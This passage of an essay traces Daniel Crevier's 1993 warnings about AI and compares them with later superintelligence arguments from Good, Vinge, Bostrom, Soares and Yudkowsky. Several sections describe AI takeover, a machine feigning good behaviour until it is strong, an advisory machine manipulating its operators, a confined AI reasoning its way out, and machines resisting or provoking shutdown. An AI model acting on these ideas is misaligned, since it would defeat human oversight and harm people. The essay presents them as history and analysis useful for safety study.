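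The same premise affects whether machines would be worthy successors. In 1970 Good imagined machines carrying on a complex society after humans had died out. If they could not be conscious, he wrote, this would be "only a zombie world", with nobody to take an interest in it. He put its value at zero, which he still thought better than societies in which most people had lived in misery. If Crevier is right that organisation is what matters to a mind, a better outcome is possible, because a machine species could have lives of its own. His view does not show that any particular machine would have such a life, or that its life would make up for the loss of human ones.

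Noble read Crevier's remark as part of a long religious tradition within technology. He found a recurring wish in AI research for disembodied intelligence as a step toward personal immortality, and placed Crevier in this history alongside Turing, Minsky and Moravec. A sentence about compatibility is weak evidence that Crevier himself had this wish. The essay adds that the technological hope differs from Christian teaching, which promises the resurrection of the body through God's grace.

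Noble's social criticism applies to uploading whatever Crevier's motives were. He argued that the technological version of salvation had never been meant for everyone, and the essay concludes that only the very few who could afford it would benefit. A robot surgeon, a brain scanner and a computer able to run a human mind would at first be extremely expensive. The people with the most to fear from being replaced would be the least able to pay if machines were taking jobs by then.

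## How do his warnings compare with later arguments about superintelligence?

*The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (Perry, 2009), a magazine review named after Crevier's book, summarizes the three possible futures he described in his last chapter. In the "colossus" scenario, machines take over the planet and either keep people completely dependent, like laboratory animals, or eliminate them. In the "big brother" scenario, people survive but lose much of their privacy and freedom to choose how to live. In the "blissful" scenario, the benefits outweigh the harms, and people may even become immortal through brain implants and uploading. Crevier also allowed that AI might never fulfil its promises. He did not say which outcome he expected, though Perry thought his sympathies were clearly with the optimists.

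These scenarios describe where AI might lead, while later writers on superintelligence concentrated on how it would get there, especially why a machine would take over and why nobody could stop it. Perry and the other reviewers credit Crevier with very little on either question, although several of the main arguments were already in print.

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In 1965 he gave the argument its best-known form. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that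 man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Burden and colleagues (2023) read that proviso as a hint of danger in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI.

How fast the process runs depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose that the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and that each later machine needs half as long as the one before. The whole sequence then fits into four years:

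2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If every step takes two years instead, because better designs are also harder to find, progress is steady and there is no explosion. Good's argument shows that machines could take over the work of improving machines, but not that the work would speed up.

Crevier at most hinted at an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves. Perry reports that Crevier considered machines beyond the human level, but does not mention self-improvement. The name "colossus" recalls Jones's novel, whose computer improves itself until it can seize power, but the name alone is weak evidence that Crevier shared the novel's argument. The omission matters because a forecast based on computing power gives people decades of warning, while an intelligence explosion might give them very little.

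Vinge centred his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* on the intelligence explosion. He presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, a month before Crevier's book came out. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that still has a few years left. Crevier expected computers to have common sense by about 2020, so the two men predicted very different events for nearly the same date.

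Vinge also thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good himself later became more pessimistic. He had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to an extract published by Gizmodo from a book about his idea, he thought such machines were both inescapable and beneficial. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

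### From a machine's power to its goals

Crevier's colossus is dangerous because it is powerful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, argued that the danger depends on what the machine is trying to do as well as on its power. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and nothing in that skill makes one goal better than another. If he is right, a very intelligent machine won't necessarily become wise or kind.

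Bostrom's other main premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A machine will usually achieve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it continues to exist, keeps the goal and acquires more resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Bostrom's example was a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could harm people without being hostile to them, because they are likely to interfere and because both they and the Earth contain material for paperclips.

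The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in a sceptical article by Shermer (2017), objected that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. His criticism works well against stories in which machines want to rule simply because they are intelligent. It works less well against Bostrom's paperclip machine, which seeks control only because control helps it make paperclips. Crevier's reviewers mention no motive for the machines in his colossus scenario, so it is open to Pinker's objection in a way that Bostrom's argument is not. None of the reviewers credits Crevier with either the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

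The orthogonality thesis did not exist in 1993, but fiction had anticipated instrumental convergence. As *AI Risk & Opportunity* notes, in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* a self-improving program spreads from computer to computer, protects itself and gathers resources. It then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom later called this kind of deception a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops when it no longer needs to.

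If machines will pursue whatever goal they have, people need to choose that goal well. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", treating this as a single instruction. Burden and colleagues explain why it is harder than it sounds. A machine told to end world hunger could do so by killing the hungry. Adding limits does not always help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down can never be certain of its count, so it might turn the planet into equipment for recounting them.

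According to pedrochaves's wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought*, Minsky, whom Crevier interviewed for the book, worried in 1984 that people would struggle to make AI do what they wanted because they cannot express their true desires. Good had suggested a way round this problem in 1982: build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the philosophical questions. But people would have to trust the machine before they could trust its answer. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement would be needed.

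Crevier came nearest to this subject when he asked whether people could rely on machines for moral choices. His question assumes that a machine might have poor moral judgement, and Perry's remark that Crevier expected great benefits "if handled correctly" assumes that someone could handle AI badly. Neither suggests that people might be unable to state what they want.

### Could people keep control?

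People who doubt that machines will have good goals may still hope to switch off a bad one. Shermer quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a takeover and turn the computers off. Good had answered this in 1970. He argued that a machine that gives advice could recommend who should operate it and that they should be well paid. It could choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. The machine would not need to use force itself, because people would carry out its recommendations. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians", and hoped that researchers would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

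Vinge's case against confining a superintelligent machine relies on how fast it would think. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each day outside would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. But speed cannot replace information, and a prisoner who knows little about the masters might spend much of that time guessing. The masters could also ignore all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

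Later researchers asked whether a machine could be designed to accept being switched off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues showed that this is difficult if the machine always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

- If being shut down scores 2, the machine does better by keeping people away from the button.
- If being shut down scores 9, the machine does better by making people press it, perhaps by frightening them.
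- If being shut down also scores 6, the machine has a reason to gamble. A plan with equal chances of scoring 10 or 0 is worth only 5 on average. But if the machine can force a shutdown whenever the plan goes badly, the plan is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

The result depends on the machine consistently maximising some score. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence would have to.

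Yudkowsky and Soares dropped much of this framework in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argued from how companies make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a modern system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, so the drives that produce those outputs may be quite different from the ones its makers wanted. They noted that evolution shaped people to eat nourishing food and have children, yet people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They concluded that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt.

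In 2000, Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, believing that a superintelligence's makers could control it if they made it friendly. By 2023, he thought humanity was doomed, according to *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents* (Kushner, 2023). The article presents his view alongside that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to offer a chance of immortality. Thirty years earlier, Crevier had described much the same two outcomes in one chapter and declined to choose between them.

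The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because developers can test a system and retrain it, while evolution had no plan that could be corrected. How much this helps depends on how informative the tests are. A machine capable of a treacherous turn would behave well in every test while it was still weak. This also makes Crevier's question about trust harder, because a good record would not show how a machine will act once people depend on it.

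### Rivalry and handing over decisions

Competition between states was an old theme by 1993, and Cade had already used it in an argument in 1966. Vinge extended it to economic and even artistic competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also argued that competition would undermine built-in rules, since rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted one. Bostrom later connected competition to the control problem, arguing that developers in a close race have a reason to spend less on safety because they might lose the lead in the time it takes.

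None of the reviews mentions Crevier discussing a race, so the name "colossus" is again the only hint that he did. His question about reliance applies even without a race, because people may hand decisions to machines simply to get better ones.

Completing a task for people is different from governing them, but the difference can disappear for the vital decisions in business, science and law that Crevier asked about. A system that decides most court cases, rather than just one, is governing, even if nobody voted to give it that role. Good's machine needed no weapons because it too could govern by making such decisions.

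Sceptics doubt that events will reach that point quickly. Shermer complained that predictions of disaster rest on a long chain of ifs. The complaint has some force, because six independent steps that are each 80 percent likely have only a 26 percent chance of all happening. But a 26 percent chance of catastrophe would still be a reason to act. Shermer also quoted Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. That comparison depended on advanced AI being far off, and it has weakened as models have improved. The astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, put Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Burden and colleagues considered his scepticism reasonable, because neither a formal theory nor observations supported the early arguments.

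Crevier's big brother scenario remains possible even if the sceptics are right about superintelligence. Employers and governments can use ordinary AI to watch people and restrict their choices, without an intelligence explosion or an AI with strange goals.

### Did his warnings influence anyone?

There is little sign that Crevier's warnings influenced later arguments about superintelligence. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* runs to 1993 and includes Moravec's *Mind Children* and Vinge's essay, but not Crevier. Muehlhauser was listing significant new ideas, so he may have left Crevier out because his scenarios were not new. The wiki article by pedrochaves also omits him, but it is based on Muehlhauser's work and so adds almost no further evidence. The notes to Burden and colleagues' history, an independent account, do not cite him either.

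Researchers concerned with AI risk knew Crevier's book. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh quoted his remark that people might have acted on Dreyfus's criticisms much earlier if Dreyfus had made them less aggressively. The article also cites Omohundro and Bostrom, so the three researchers were familiar with the newer arguments about superintelligence, but they used Crevier only as a historian. Muehlhauser did the same in his 2016 study of forecasts.

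Later writers did take up Crevier's speculations on one subject, immortality. Noble quoted him on survival after death, and at least one other writer on religion and technology has repeated the point. Perry, who gave the fullest summary of the last chapter, was writing for a cryonics magazine. He mentioned that Crevier was a member of Alcor, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Minsky was also a member. Crevier's membership is better evidence of a personal interest in outliving his body than the sentence Noble quoted, and it may help explain his sympathy for the blissful scenario.

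The book had a modest reach among computer scientists. By May 2016 the ACM Digital Library had recorded 16 citations of it, though that count misses many books and articles in other fields. Library users had little reason to look in it for warnings, because its description in the WorldCat catalogue covers the founders, their feuds, expert systems and the search for common sense, but does not mention machines more intelligent than people.
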